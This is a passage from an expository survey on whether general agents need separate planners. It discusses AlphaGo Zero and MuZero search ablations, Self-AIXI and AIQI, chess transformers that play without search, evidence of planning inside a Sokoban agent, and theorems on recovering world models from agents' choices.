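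### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

Go programs provide the clearest measurement of how much search can add to a perfect model. AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017) learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves, and won 100 games to 0 against an earlier version that had defeated a champion. It combines the rules of Go with a neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Its tree search uses the probabilities to decide which moves to examine and the estimates to judge the resulting positions.

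DeepMind also tested the network without the search, always playing the move to which the network gave the highest probability. This version had an Elo rating of 3,055, against 5,185 for the full program. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, so a lead of 2,130 corresponds to about 200,000 to 1, though the formula isn't precise for gaps this large. The two players had the same model of the game and the same network, and differed only in the search.

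The network alone was a strong player, rated slightly below the version that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. But search had also helped produce that strength. During training, the program searched before every move, and its engineers trained the network to match the moves the search selected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the resulting cycle, in which search supplies better training targets and training improves the next search. Networks that play chess well without search have also learned from the evaluations of a program that searches.

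AlphaGo Zero also conflicts with the second premise, that only the predictor adapts. Its model of the environment, the rules of Go, never changed. Everything it learned went into the network that guides its choice of moves.

The network predicts who will win under a particular policy, with winning as the goal. AIXI's mixture contains no such estimates, because expectimax does the evaluation. A defender of the premise could still count the network as part of the predictor, since its estimates are predictions. But that predictor would already contain the results of planning, so we could no longer credit it with generality independent of a planner.

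### Where planning helps MuZero

MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, also learns its own model. It converts observations into an internal state and predicts how each action will change that state and what reward will follow. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when search plays a smaller part in MuZero, using eight tasks: two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three simulated movement tasks. Scores were scaled so that an untrained policy scored 0% and the full program scored 100%.

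| How the agent uses search | Median score |
|---|---|
| One step of lookahead, for training targets only | 46.7% |
| Full search for training targets | 68.5% |
| Full search to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Full search for both | 90.3% |
| Full search for both, and to choose actions in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from planning during training, when search improves the targets and leads the agent into more useful situations. Removing search from the finished agent lowered the median score by less than 10 points, though the loss was large in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a jointed pendulum. Searching two steps deep during training gave reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban. These results therefore do not support the opposite thesis either, that an agent needs a deep search whenever it acts.

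Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the learned model with the actual simulator, which shows how much a better predictor helps. The median score across environments rose by only about two points. Ms. Pac-Man was an exception. Its score more than doubled with a large search, but the simulator also gave the agent hidden information, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again.

Performance collapsed when the perfect simulator was paired with a different planner, breadth-first search, which examines every action instead of concentrating on promising ones. In Sokoban, five steps of this search examine each of the five available actions once, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. The agent did much worse this way than the trained policy did without any search. Since the simulator was exact, the fault was in the value estimates, which were probably unreliable for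 actions the policy rarely took. Examining every action would then have led the agent to choose some whose values were badly overestimated.

In the test closest to the question of generality, agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in the simplified Pac-Man then played in mazes of a different kind. Searching with the perfect simulator helped, especially after training on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved. Searching with the learned model made results worse beyond a few hundred simulated steps, and at several thousand, so did searching with the simulator. In this case, knowing exactly how the new mazes worked was not enough to make the agent good at them. The agent also needed values and a policy that carried over, and Hamrick and colleagues remark that an agent with those might not need the model.

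The experiments are several years old and cover small, mostly deterministic tasks, with a separate agent trained for each. We cannot infer from them how much search contributes to a current general-purpose system. Genewein and colleagues (2026) still list robust planning among the practical weaknesses of today's models.

### What unlimited computation concedes

The best argument that generality lies in the predictor alone is that planning adds no knowledge. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, and Leike and Hutter note that exhaustive search would find it with infinite computation. Given ξ, a goal and a horizon, AIXI's policy follows from a few lines of expectimax, so nearly all of the agent's information, measured in bits, is in the predictor.

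However, the same reasoning applies to the predictor. Solomonoff induction is also one short procedure, the same in every environment. Its weights follow from the prior and the history, just as AIXI's actions follow from the weights. If expectimax cannot be a source of generality because it is short and unchanging, neither can Solomonoff induction, which leaves the data as the only source.

The contest's FAQ illustrates how a program can contain information without making it usable. If the universe runs on simple laws from a simple beginning, a program of a few kilobytes could simulate it and print enwik9 from the place where Wikipedia appears. This program would contain all the information in the file, but nobody could use it to answer a question about roses. The FAQ also mentions a theoretical penalty for slowness of one bit for each doubling of running time. Taking 30 days instead of one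 second adds only 21 bits, less than three characters of text. The contest therefore sets a hard limit of about 100 hours, and the FAQ acknowledges that real AI systems will also face limits.

Within such limits, a planner needs shortcuts, and good shortcuts differ from one environment to another. AlphaGo Zero had to learn which Go moves were worth considering, and that knowledge would not help it open the door with 60 switches. In AIXI, only the predictor adapts because the planner can search exhaustively, but a bounded agent also has to learn how to plan.

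Genewein and colleagues point out that a large enough network can store solutions once a search has found them. The planner then has less to compute, but the stored solutions depend on the goal of the search. For example, AlphaGo Zero's estimates of who will win are little use to a player who wants the game to end quickly, although the rules of Go are just as useful for that goal.

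## Universal agents without a separate planner

A network that stores the results of a search still depends on that search. Two idealized agents, Self-AIXI and AIQI, learn to act well in general environments without searching through courses of action. Self-AIXI predicts its own future behaviour, and AIQI predicts its future reward. Each then chooses the next action with the highest predicted return.

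### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) builds on programs such as AlphaGo Zero and MuZero, which train a network to predict the moves their own search selects. This worked well in practice, but little theory explained when it leads to optimal behaviour. Self-AIXI takes the idea to its limit by learning to predict its own actions and doing no search.

The agent keeps AIXI's mixture over environments, ξ, and adds a mixture over policies:

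$$\zeta(a_t\mid h_{<t})=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h_{<t})\,\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t}).$$

A policy's weight ω rises when that policy gave the agent's latest action a higher probability than the mixture ζ did. The mixture is therefore a self-model, which learns what the agent tends to do just as ξ learns what the environment tends to do.

Let $Q^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t},a)$ be the return that the agent can expect in ξ if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. Self-AIXI's policy is

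$$\pi_S(h_{<t})=\arg\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t},a).$$

AIXI instead assumes that the best possible actions will follow $a$. In the AIXI equation, the difference affects every maximum after the first:

$$\text{AIXI:}\quad \max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots$$

$$\text{Self-AIXI:}\quad \max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\sum_{a_{t+1}}\zeta(a_{t+1}\mid h_{<t+1})\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots$$

Self-AIXI averages over its own later actions, just as both agents average over percepts.

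The two-world example shows how this can go right or wrong. Suppose an agent plays the two-step game many times, and each time chance selects world B with probability 0.4. After a risky opening, the sensible second action is to repeat it if the reward was 1 and to play safe if it was 0. If the self-model gives this sensible action probability $q$, the risky opening is worth

$$0.4\,\bigl(1+q+0.5(1-q)\bigr)+0.6\,(0.5q)=0.6+0.5q.$$

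A self-model with no data yet gives every action probability 1/2. The risky opening is then worth 0.85 and the safe one 0.95, so the agent chooses the safe one. It soon learns that it also plays safe in the second step, which raises the value of the safe opening to 1.0. The risky opening is better only if $q$ is above 0.8.

In fact $q$ should be 1, because with one step left Self-AIXI always takes the action with the higher expected reward. But the agent never takes the risky action first, so it never observes what it would do next. Unless the self-model can generalize from other situations, the agent will always choose the safe action and miss the 1.1 that expectimax would get.

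### What the convergence theorem assumes

Catt and colleagues' main theorem is that Self-AIXI's value approaches AIXI's, as measured by the mixture that both agents use. For every environment μ in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_\mu\bigl[V^*_\xi(h_{<t})-V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h_{<t})\bigr]\to 0.$$

The proof first shows that the predictions of the self-model ζ converge along the agent's actual history, for the same reason that AIXI's predictions of percepts do. Once ζ predicts the agent well, choosing the best next action hardly improves on the value already expected under ζ. A policy that no single change of action can improve should then be close to optimal.

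The theorem assumes that the class of policies in ζ contains Self-AIXI's own policy and that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which limits how much worse things may be on paths that it avoids. On average, the shortfall from the best value after the worst next action may be at most $1+\alpha$ times the shortfall after the action taken, with $1+\alpha<1/\gamma$. At γ = 0.95, the first shortfall may therefore be at most about 5% larger than the second. If a single change of action can then gain less than β, the total shortfall is below $\beta/(1-\gamma(1+\alpha))$, or about 0.032 for β = 0.001 and α = 0.02. Some such condition is necessary because, as in the two-step game, the behaviour that the self-model predicts may fall short only after an opening that the agent never tries.

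Catt and colleagues conjectured that the off-policy condition holds except in exotic cases. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) pointed out that nobody had shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. Kim and Lee removed the need for the condition by making the agent act at random with a small probability τ. In the two-step game with τ = 0.1, the agent sometimes opens with the risky action and sees itself respond sensibly 95% of the time. The risky opening is then worth 1.075 and the safe one 0.995, so the agent switches to the risky one.

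Self-AIXI with random exploration comes within any chosen ε of the best value in the true environment, which AIXI cannot guarantee. Without random exploration, Catt and colleagues' theorem guarantees at most that Self-AIXI matches AIXI's performance, which depends on AIXI's prior.

Wyeth and colleagues also found that one of the 2023 equations leaves out an update on the agent's present action. Suppose the self-model contains only two policies, "always risky" and "always safe", each with weight 1/2. Taking the risky action shows that the agent is following "always risky", so it should expect to repeat the action even after a reward of 0. The risky opening is then worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, compared with 0.85 without the update. An agent that updates treats its present action as evidence about its later ones, as evidential decision theory recommends. Wyeth and colleagues think the omission was probably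 unintended.

### Testing self-prediction

Catt and colleagues compared two versions of MC-AIXI-CTW, the program from the first section that combines context tree weighting with Monte Carlo tree search. When the original program simulates a possible future, it fills in its later actions at random. The self-predicting version fills them in with a second context tree that has learned from its past actions. Each version ran once for 10,000 steps in each of five small environments, simulating 500 futures per decision.

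| Environment | Average reward, random later actions | Average reward, self-predicted later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Simplified poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Self-prediction helped in the first three environments and made no significant difference in the other two. The figures are averages over the last 2,000 steps of a single run, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The experiment shows that a self-model can make search more efficient, but because both versions kept the tree search, it does not test an agent without search.

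### AIQI

Self-AIXI still needs a model of the environment, but Kim and Lee's agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction, has none. It predicts only its return over the next $H$ steps, rounded down to one of $M$ levels.

AIQI's hypotheses are return-predictors, rules that assign a probability to each level of return, given the history and the next action. The agent averages over them and updates their weights by Bayes' rule, based on how well they predicted past returns. AIXI applies the same kind of induction to environments.

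However, the agent can compute the return from a step only $H$ steps later. With $H=3$, the return from step 7 is the discounted sum of the rewards at steps 7, 8 and 9, so the agent can compute it by step 10. The return from step 8 also depends on the reward at step 10, which the agent has not yet received. AIQI therefore inserts past returns into the history only at every $N$th step, where $N$ is at least $H$. With $N=3$, the predictor for step 10 uses a history that includes the returns from steps 1, 4 and 7. A second predictor handles steps 2, 5, 8 and 11, and a third handles steps 3, 6, 9 and 12.

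To choose an action, AIQI calculates the average predicted return for each one:

$$\hat Q(h_{<t},a)=\sum_{z} z\,\psi(z\mid h_{<t}a).$$

Here $z$ is a level of return and ψ is the mixture of return-predictors. With probability $1-\tau$ the agent takes the action with the highest average return, and otherwise it picks an action at random (ε-greedy choice). The agent never simulates what the environment would do.

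AIQI avoids the mistake of return conditioning in the gambling example. It predicts the returns that follow each action and averages them over good and bad luck, so it would prefer the sure 5.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, which means that its value eventually stays within ε of the best achievable. Its return predictions converge to the true returns of its own policy. The predictions also become accurate on paths the agent would otherwise avoid, because random exploration gives every short course of action some probability. Since AIQI nearly always takes the action with the highest prediction, changing any single action would then gain it little. The small gaps at each step add up to a small total gap from the best achievable value.

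With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires at most one exploratory step in 2,000, at least 2,000 levels of return, a horizon of 149 steps and a period of 226. If there are two actions, this exploration guarantees a probability of only about $10^{-36}$ of trying a particular sequence of ten actions. The theorem does not limit how long learning takes. AIQI never stops exploring, so it will eventually fall into any trap that a short sequence of wrong actions can always reach.

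Kim and Lee tested a version of AIQI that uses context tree weighting against MC-AIXI-CTW in rock-paper-scissors, simplified poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs of each. AIQI earned more reward for a given amount of computing time in all three, mainly because it does no tree search. However, AIQI had 100,000 steps of experience while MC-AIXI-CTW had 10,000, and Kim and Lee had reduced the number of simulations that MC-AIXI-CTW used in the grid. MC-AIXI-CTW can also play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. The results favour return prediction when computing time is scarce and experience is easy to collect.

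### Grain of truth and reflective oracles

AIXI needs a correct hypothesis only about its environment. AIQI's returns also depend on its own later actions, so its hypotheses must include the returns that its own policy produces. But that policy depends on the average over all the hypotheses, which makes the requirement circular. Self-AIXI has a similar problem, since its self-model must contain a policy that depends on the self-model.

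Game theorists call this the grain-of-truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993 for players who learn to predict one another. Each player's prior must give some weight to what the others actually do, which in turn depends on what they predict. The class of all computable policies does not meet this condition, because a mixture over that class is generally not computable. An agent that uses the mixture is then generally not computable either, so it falls outside the class.

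As in the embedded framework, an oracle solves the problem in theory. A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program itself consults the oracle. Suppose a program uses the oracle to check whether its own output will be 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of the answer. A fixed "yes" or "no" would be wrong. If the oracle instead gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The oracle may answer at random only when the probability equals the threshold in the question, as it does here.

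For the same reason, AIQI must be able to break ties at random. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who maximizes expected reward has a reason to randomize only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected reward. With a reflective oracle, the players' beliefs can settle at the point where the two are equal.

Wyeth and colleagues used such oracles to construct a class of policies that contains every computable policy and a version of Self-AIXI. This showed that an assumption the 2023 theorem had left unproved can be met. AIQI satisfies its own condition in the same way if its hypotheses include every return-predictor that a program can compute with the oracle. No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, but some reflective oracles are limit computable, as AIXI's predictor is. Wyeth and colleagues doubt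 that separate real players would all share one oracle, but find it more reasonable that a single agent would use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and its environment.

### Learning from someone else's history

AIQI's predictions combine facts about the environment with facts about the agent that was acting, which makes it worse than AIXI at learning from another agent's behaviour. Kim and Lee prove this with a game played in rounds of several steps. Choosing action 1 at every step earns a reward of 1 at the end of the round. Starting with action 1 but choosing a different action later earns 0, and starting with any other action earns a reward such as 0.3.

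Suppose AIQI learns from the history of a clumsy player who completes only 15% of the rounds that start with action 1. It correctly learns that action 1 has led to an average reward of 0.15 and the alternatives to 0.3. It therefore avoids action 1, although it could earn 1 by completing the round. More data from the same player would only confirm these averages.

An agent with a correct model of the game would attribute the low average to the player's choices. AIXI can learn from such a history because it is self-optimizing wherever any policy is. AIQI lacks this property, so it needs to generate its own experience for its predictions to describe what it would do.

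### What remains of planning

Self-AIXI and AIQI still plan, because they choose between courses of action by their predicted results, but the courses they compare differ only in the next action.

| Agent | What it predicts | What it maximizes over | Where reward comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Percepts | Every action up to the horizon | As the score of each predicted future |
| Self-AIXI | Percepts and its own later actions | The next action | As the score of each predicted future |
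| AIQI | Its own return | The next action | As the quantity it predicts |

Neither agent could improve without this one maximization over the next action. If Self-AIXI sampled its actions from ζ, it would learn to predict its own habits accurately but never change them. If AIQI always acted at random, it would learn only the average return of acting at random. Choosing the best next action makes the agent's behaviour slightly better, the predictor learns to predict that behaviour, and the agent uses the new prediction to make its next choice. Over the agent's lifetime, repeating this cycle takes the place of AIXI's maximizations over later actions.

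The prediction target also matters. Unlike a predictor of weather or text, a predictor of return ranks actions, because whoever defined the return has already decided which outcomes count as good.

### Chess without search during play

Chess shows how well a learned value predictor can work in practice. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million online games and used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which gave about 15 billion examples. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict these estimates, using up to 270 million parameters. To play, a model rated each legal move and chose the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

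On the website Lichess, this player reached a fast-chess rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2,299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Memorization cannot explain these results, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data and nearly every game soon reaches a new position.

The transformer does not search during play, but Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds to produce each training example, for a total of about 8,900 days of computing. Ruoss and colleagues had moved most of the planning to before the game and compressed its results into the network. The compression lost some playing strength. In a tournament among programs, the transformer rated 2,299 and the Stockfish version that had supplied its examples rated 2,711, a gap that corresponds to odds of more than 10 to 1 in Stockfish's favor.

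*Stop Regressing* (2024) reports that, with a different training loss, the 270-million-parameter design matched AlphaZero on chess puzzles when AlphaZero used 400 simulated continuations per move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes networks trained to play well rather than to copy a search engine. In one position, the largest network recognizes a defence that the opponent cannot break, and so finds the only move that saves the game.

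In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the Leela Chess Zero network, which also plays at grandmaster level without search. They approximated its layers with simpler, interpretable components, such as one that responds to squares a bishop can reach. They then suppressed individual components and measured how the network's choice of move changed. The computations behind different candidate moves ran largely in parallel, whereas a conventional search program examines continuations one after another.

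In one example from Lin and colleagues, White could give checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. A program that tried every legal move would have found the mate. Lin and colleagues traced the mating move's low probability to components that gave too much weight to defensive concerns around one of White's pawns.

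### Plans inside a model-free Sokoban agent

The chess transformer learned from a program that plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent can learn to plan from reward alone, without a planner to copy or a built-in model of its environment. They trained DRC, a type of network that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2019, on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable. DRC does three rounds of internal computation before each move, and researchers already knew that it solves more levels when given extra time at the start.

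That could have resulted from complicated habits, so Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

They looked for plans with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes predicted far better from the network's activity than from the board alone. Their combined predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

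The routes also changed as the network computed. They grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In some levels the agent started with an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became steadily more accurate.

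To test whether these routes influenced behaviour, they built levels with a short solution and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They altered its internal activity to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. Depending on which layer they altered, the agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of levels, compared with 28% to 34% when they made random changes of similar size. When they tried to change the route of a box instead, they succeeded in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% with random changes.

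These interventions are strong evidence that the internal routes guide the agent. The evidence that the agent evaluates those routes is weaker, because it is mainly examples where a bad route disappeared. Bush and colleagues found similar signs in a different network and in a simplified Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. DRC's design probably helped it learn to plan, since its internal grid matches the board and it repeats its computation before each move.

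### A missing module is not missing agency

If agency means choosing actions for their effect on a goal, a system without a planning module may still have agency. AIQI does no search and has no model of its environment, yet under the conditions of its theorem it eventually acts almost as well as any agent could. Nobody programmed a search procedure into the Sokoban agent, but changing the route it represented internally changed where it went.

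An agent that performs well without a search module is not necessarily planning internally. The four-line table for the two-world example gives exactly the same actions as expectimax but contains no plans. To find out whether a system plans, researchers have to test it as Bush and colleagues did, by giving it more time, presenting unfamiliar situations and altering its internal states.

It also matters whether an engineer can find the step that turns predictions into actions. In Ruoss and colleagues' action-value player, that step is a single instruction that selects the highest-rated move. Without it, the transformer only rates moves. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that directly predicts Stockfish's preferred move, so its output is already a choice. In the Sokoban agent, the same network represents the plan and selects the action, so there is no separate planner to remove.

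## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Researchers had to examine the Sokoban agent's internal activity to see its plans. A theorem from 2025 shows that if an agent is good at enough different goals, an observer without access to the agent's internals can work out how its environment responds to actions just by asking which action it would take first.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of the world, because the world is its own best model. Model-free agents that handle many tasks seemed to support him. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reply in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must learn a world model to become general, even if nobody builds one into it.

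### States, goals and failure rates

The theorem covers environments simpler than AIXI's. There are finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one and has at least two actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The environment is also communicating, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no permanent traps.

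Researchers use the term "world model" for anything from video generators to learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of every $P_{ss'}(a)$ with a known limit on its error.

The simplest goals are to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also allow alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might meet its goal either by repairing a machine through a fixed series of steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

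The agent is a policy that receives a goal along with the history. It has a failure rate of δ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of depth at most $n$, it succeeds with probability at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable. If the best policy repairs the machine or reports the fault with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed with probability at least 0.72.

### From bets to probabilities

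Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with a probability $p$ that the observer doesn't know. The observer gives the robot the goal of pressing either a left or a right button and then pushing the door ten times. If the robot pressed the left button, it succeeds if the door opens at most $k$ times, and if it pressed the right button, it succeeds if the door opens more than $k$ times.

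The robot has no influence over whether a push succeeds. It only has to come back to the door after each attempt, which a competent policy can always do because the environment is communicating and the goal has no deadline. The one decision that matters is which button to press, and this is a bet on the number of openings. If $p$ is 0.3, the probabilities are:

| $k$ | At most $k$ openings | More than $k$ openings | Better button |
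|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

An optimal robot switches to the left button at $k = 3$, the median number of openings. The observer divides 3 by the ten attempts to get 0.3. The observer needs only the robot's first action for each value of $k$, so the robot never has to push the door. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

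An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but δ limits how far off it can be. At $k = 2$, the left button offers 62% of the right button's chance of success. A robot with δ = 0.1 must achieve at least 90% of the best chance, so it has to press the right button. A robot with δ = 0.4 needs only 60%, so it may switch at $k = 2$, and the observer would then estimate 0.2.

This procedure avoids the ambiguity between planner and reward because the observer sets the goal and assumes that the agent pursues it competently. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that is competent only relative to its own beliefs, in which case the same questions recover those beliefs. For example, a robot that wrongly thinks the door opens half the time would switch at $k = 5$.

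### The error bound

For an agent with failure rate δ on goals up to depth $n$, the theorem guarantees that

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $\hat P$ is the observer's estimate. Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one to reach the door and push it and one for the result, and the button takes another. Ten attempts therefore require a depth of 21.

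For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate. If δ is 0.9, the agent's chance of success may be only a tenth of the best possible, but the error at depth 101 is still at most about 0.22.

The guarantee is weak for rare events, and an agent can meet the theorem's standard without modelling the possibility of a one-in-a-hundred accident. If a push breaks the door with probability 0.01, the error bound at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. Fifty pushes would most likely cause no breakage, since $0.99^{50}$ is about 0.61. Even an optimal robot would therefore bet on none, and the observer would estimate the probability as zero.

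### A test on agents that had models

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. In this version, the agent chooses between betting on a run of successes and betting on a run of failures. With $p = 0.3$, an optimal robot bets on three failures in a row (probability 0.34) over one opening (0.3), but on one opening over four failures in a row (0.24). These two choices alone place $p$ between 0.276 and 0.318.

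They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. The recovered probabilities had these mean errors:

| Training steps | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The procedure still worked because their average failure rate was low. Beyond a depth of about 50, asking about longer goals hardly reduced the error. The remaining error probably came from the agents' limited knowledge. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action, an agent sees each combination about 100 times. A frequency estimated from 100 trials of an event with probability 0.2 is typically off by about 0.03.

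The agents in this test were model-based, although the extraction procedure used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an agent's existing model, but it doesn't test whether a model-free agent has one.

### Why immediate goals reveal nothing

The bound gives no information at depth 1, and no better method could fix this. Richens and colleagues prove it in a second theorem about myopic agents, which are optimal for every goal that must be met in the next state but may fail at other goals. Such an agent's choices place no limit on any transition probability.

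The proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effect. Suppose a lamp lights up with probability $p$ whichever of two switches the agent presses. Both choices are then optimal for any value of $p$, so seeing the agent press the left switch reveals nothing about $p$. A myopic agent needs to know at most which action makes an outcome more likely, not how likely the outcome is. The longer goals avoid this problem because the agent's first action commits it to a prediction, and later events determine whether that prediction was right.

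### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, with some tradeoffs.

If the agent chooses at random, the result holds only for failure rates below one half. Otherwise the agent could press each button with probability 1/2 in every bet, which always achieves at least half of the best chance of success and reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. The error bound is also weaker. For a transition probability of 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.12 at depth 101, compared with 0.07 for a deterministic agent. At depth 11 it is 0.59, which is useless because no estimate of a probability of 0.5 can be off by more than 0.5.

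The same bound holds when the agent sees only partial or misleading observations of the state, even if every state looks the same. This is possible because Cifuentes still defines the goals in terms of the true states, and an agent can achieve such a goal without noticing. With no deadline, the robot could wander and push at random and would eventually make all ten attempts. It needs to know $p$ only to choose the first button. Cifuentes points out that the result might not hold if there were a penalty for taking too long, and that if goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where every state looks the same could be optimal while knowing nothing about the transitions.

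Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original procedure requires. That procedure uses goals with an enormous number of alternatives, one for every order in which successes and failures could occur. For deterministic agents with δ below one half, goals with two alternatives are enough, such as a run of successes or a run of failures. The error then shrinks in proportion to $\log n/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ of the general bound.

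Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers agents that are good only on average, as the agents in the experiment were. The observer can still recover approximate transition probabilities, even from an agent that chooses at random. But the error bound now includes a term proportional to the average failure rate, and more attempts do not reduce that term. If choosing an action in the environment amounts to setting it from outside, the recovered probabilities are interventional predictions, the kind a planner needs. They don't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

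For partly hidden environments, Nayebi has the agent bet on future observations, so that it is not rewarded for successes it cannot see. Yes-or-no bets are too coarse, because an agent makes the same bet whether an event's probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi therefore lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, an optimal agent's choices determine the event's probability to within 0.05.

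### Which goals the agent must be good at

Being good at a large number of goals isn't enough if they are the wrong kind. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, gives an example with two rooms and two actions, where these are the chances of being in room 1 at the next step:

| Current room and action | Environment P | Environment Q |
|---|---|---|
| Room 0, action a | 0.2 | 0.4 |
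| Room 0, action b | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Room 1, action a | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Room 1, action b | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the reward depends only on which room the agent is in. The best action is then always b if room 1 gives more reward and always a if room 0 does. This is true in both environments, however far ahead the agent plans. An observer who knew the optimal actions for every reward of this kind could not tell P from Q.

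Batra proves that rewards for taking particular actions in particular states narrow down the possible environments but still leave a continuous range of them. Rewards that also depend on the next state almost always identify the environment exactly. The bets on the sticky door are informative for a similar reason, since they depend on how often one particular transition occurs.

An agent with a single fixed reward provides even less evidence. AIQI can act almost optimally without an explicit model. This does not contradict the theorem, because an observer cannot ask AIQI to pursue a different goal. The theorem would apply if an environment displayed a new goal at the start of each task and the agent learned to succeed at all of them. Its choices would then have to vary with the goal, and would reveal the transition probabilities regardless of how the agent made those choices.

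### Information without a component

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025, conference proceedings version) concludes that a general agent "must have learned a predictive model of its environment". The proof supports this if having a model means that the transition probabilities can be recovered from the agent's policy. It doesn't show that the agent has a separate part that stores or computes them.

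Like the device with the four-line table, a robot could contain only a list of which button to press for each value of $k$. An observer could find the point where the entries change and calculate that $p$ is about 0.3. A long enough list would reveal every transition in the environment. The observer could use the recovered model to predict the results of actions, but the robot could not. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses one to plan.

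One could object that no real agent could store such a list. By Cifuentes's count, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, while the 20-state environment has only 2,000 transition probabilities. An agent of limited size that handled all those goals would very likely store something like the probabilities and calculate its answers from them. This is a good reason to look for a model inside a capable agent, but it depends on memory limits that are not among the theorem's assumptions. Finding the model would still require experiments on the agent's internals, like those on the Sokoban agent.

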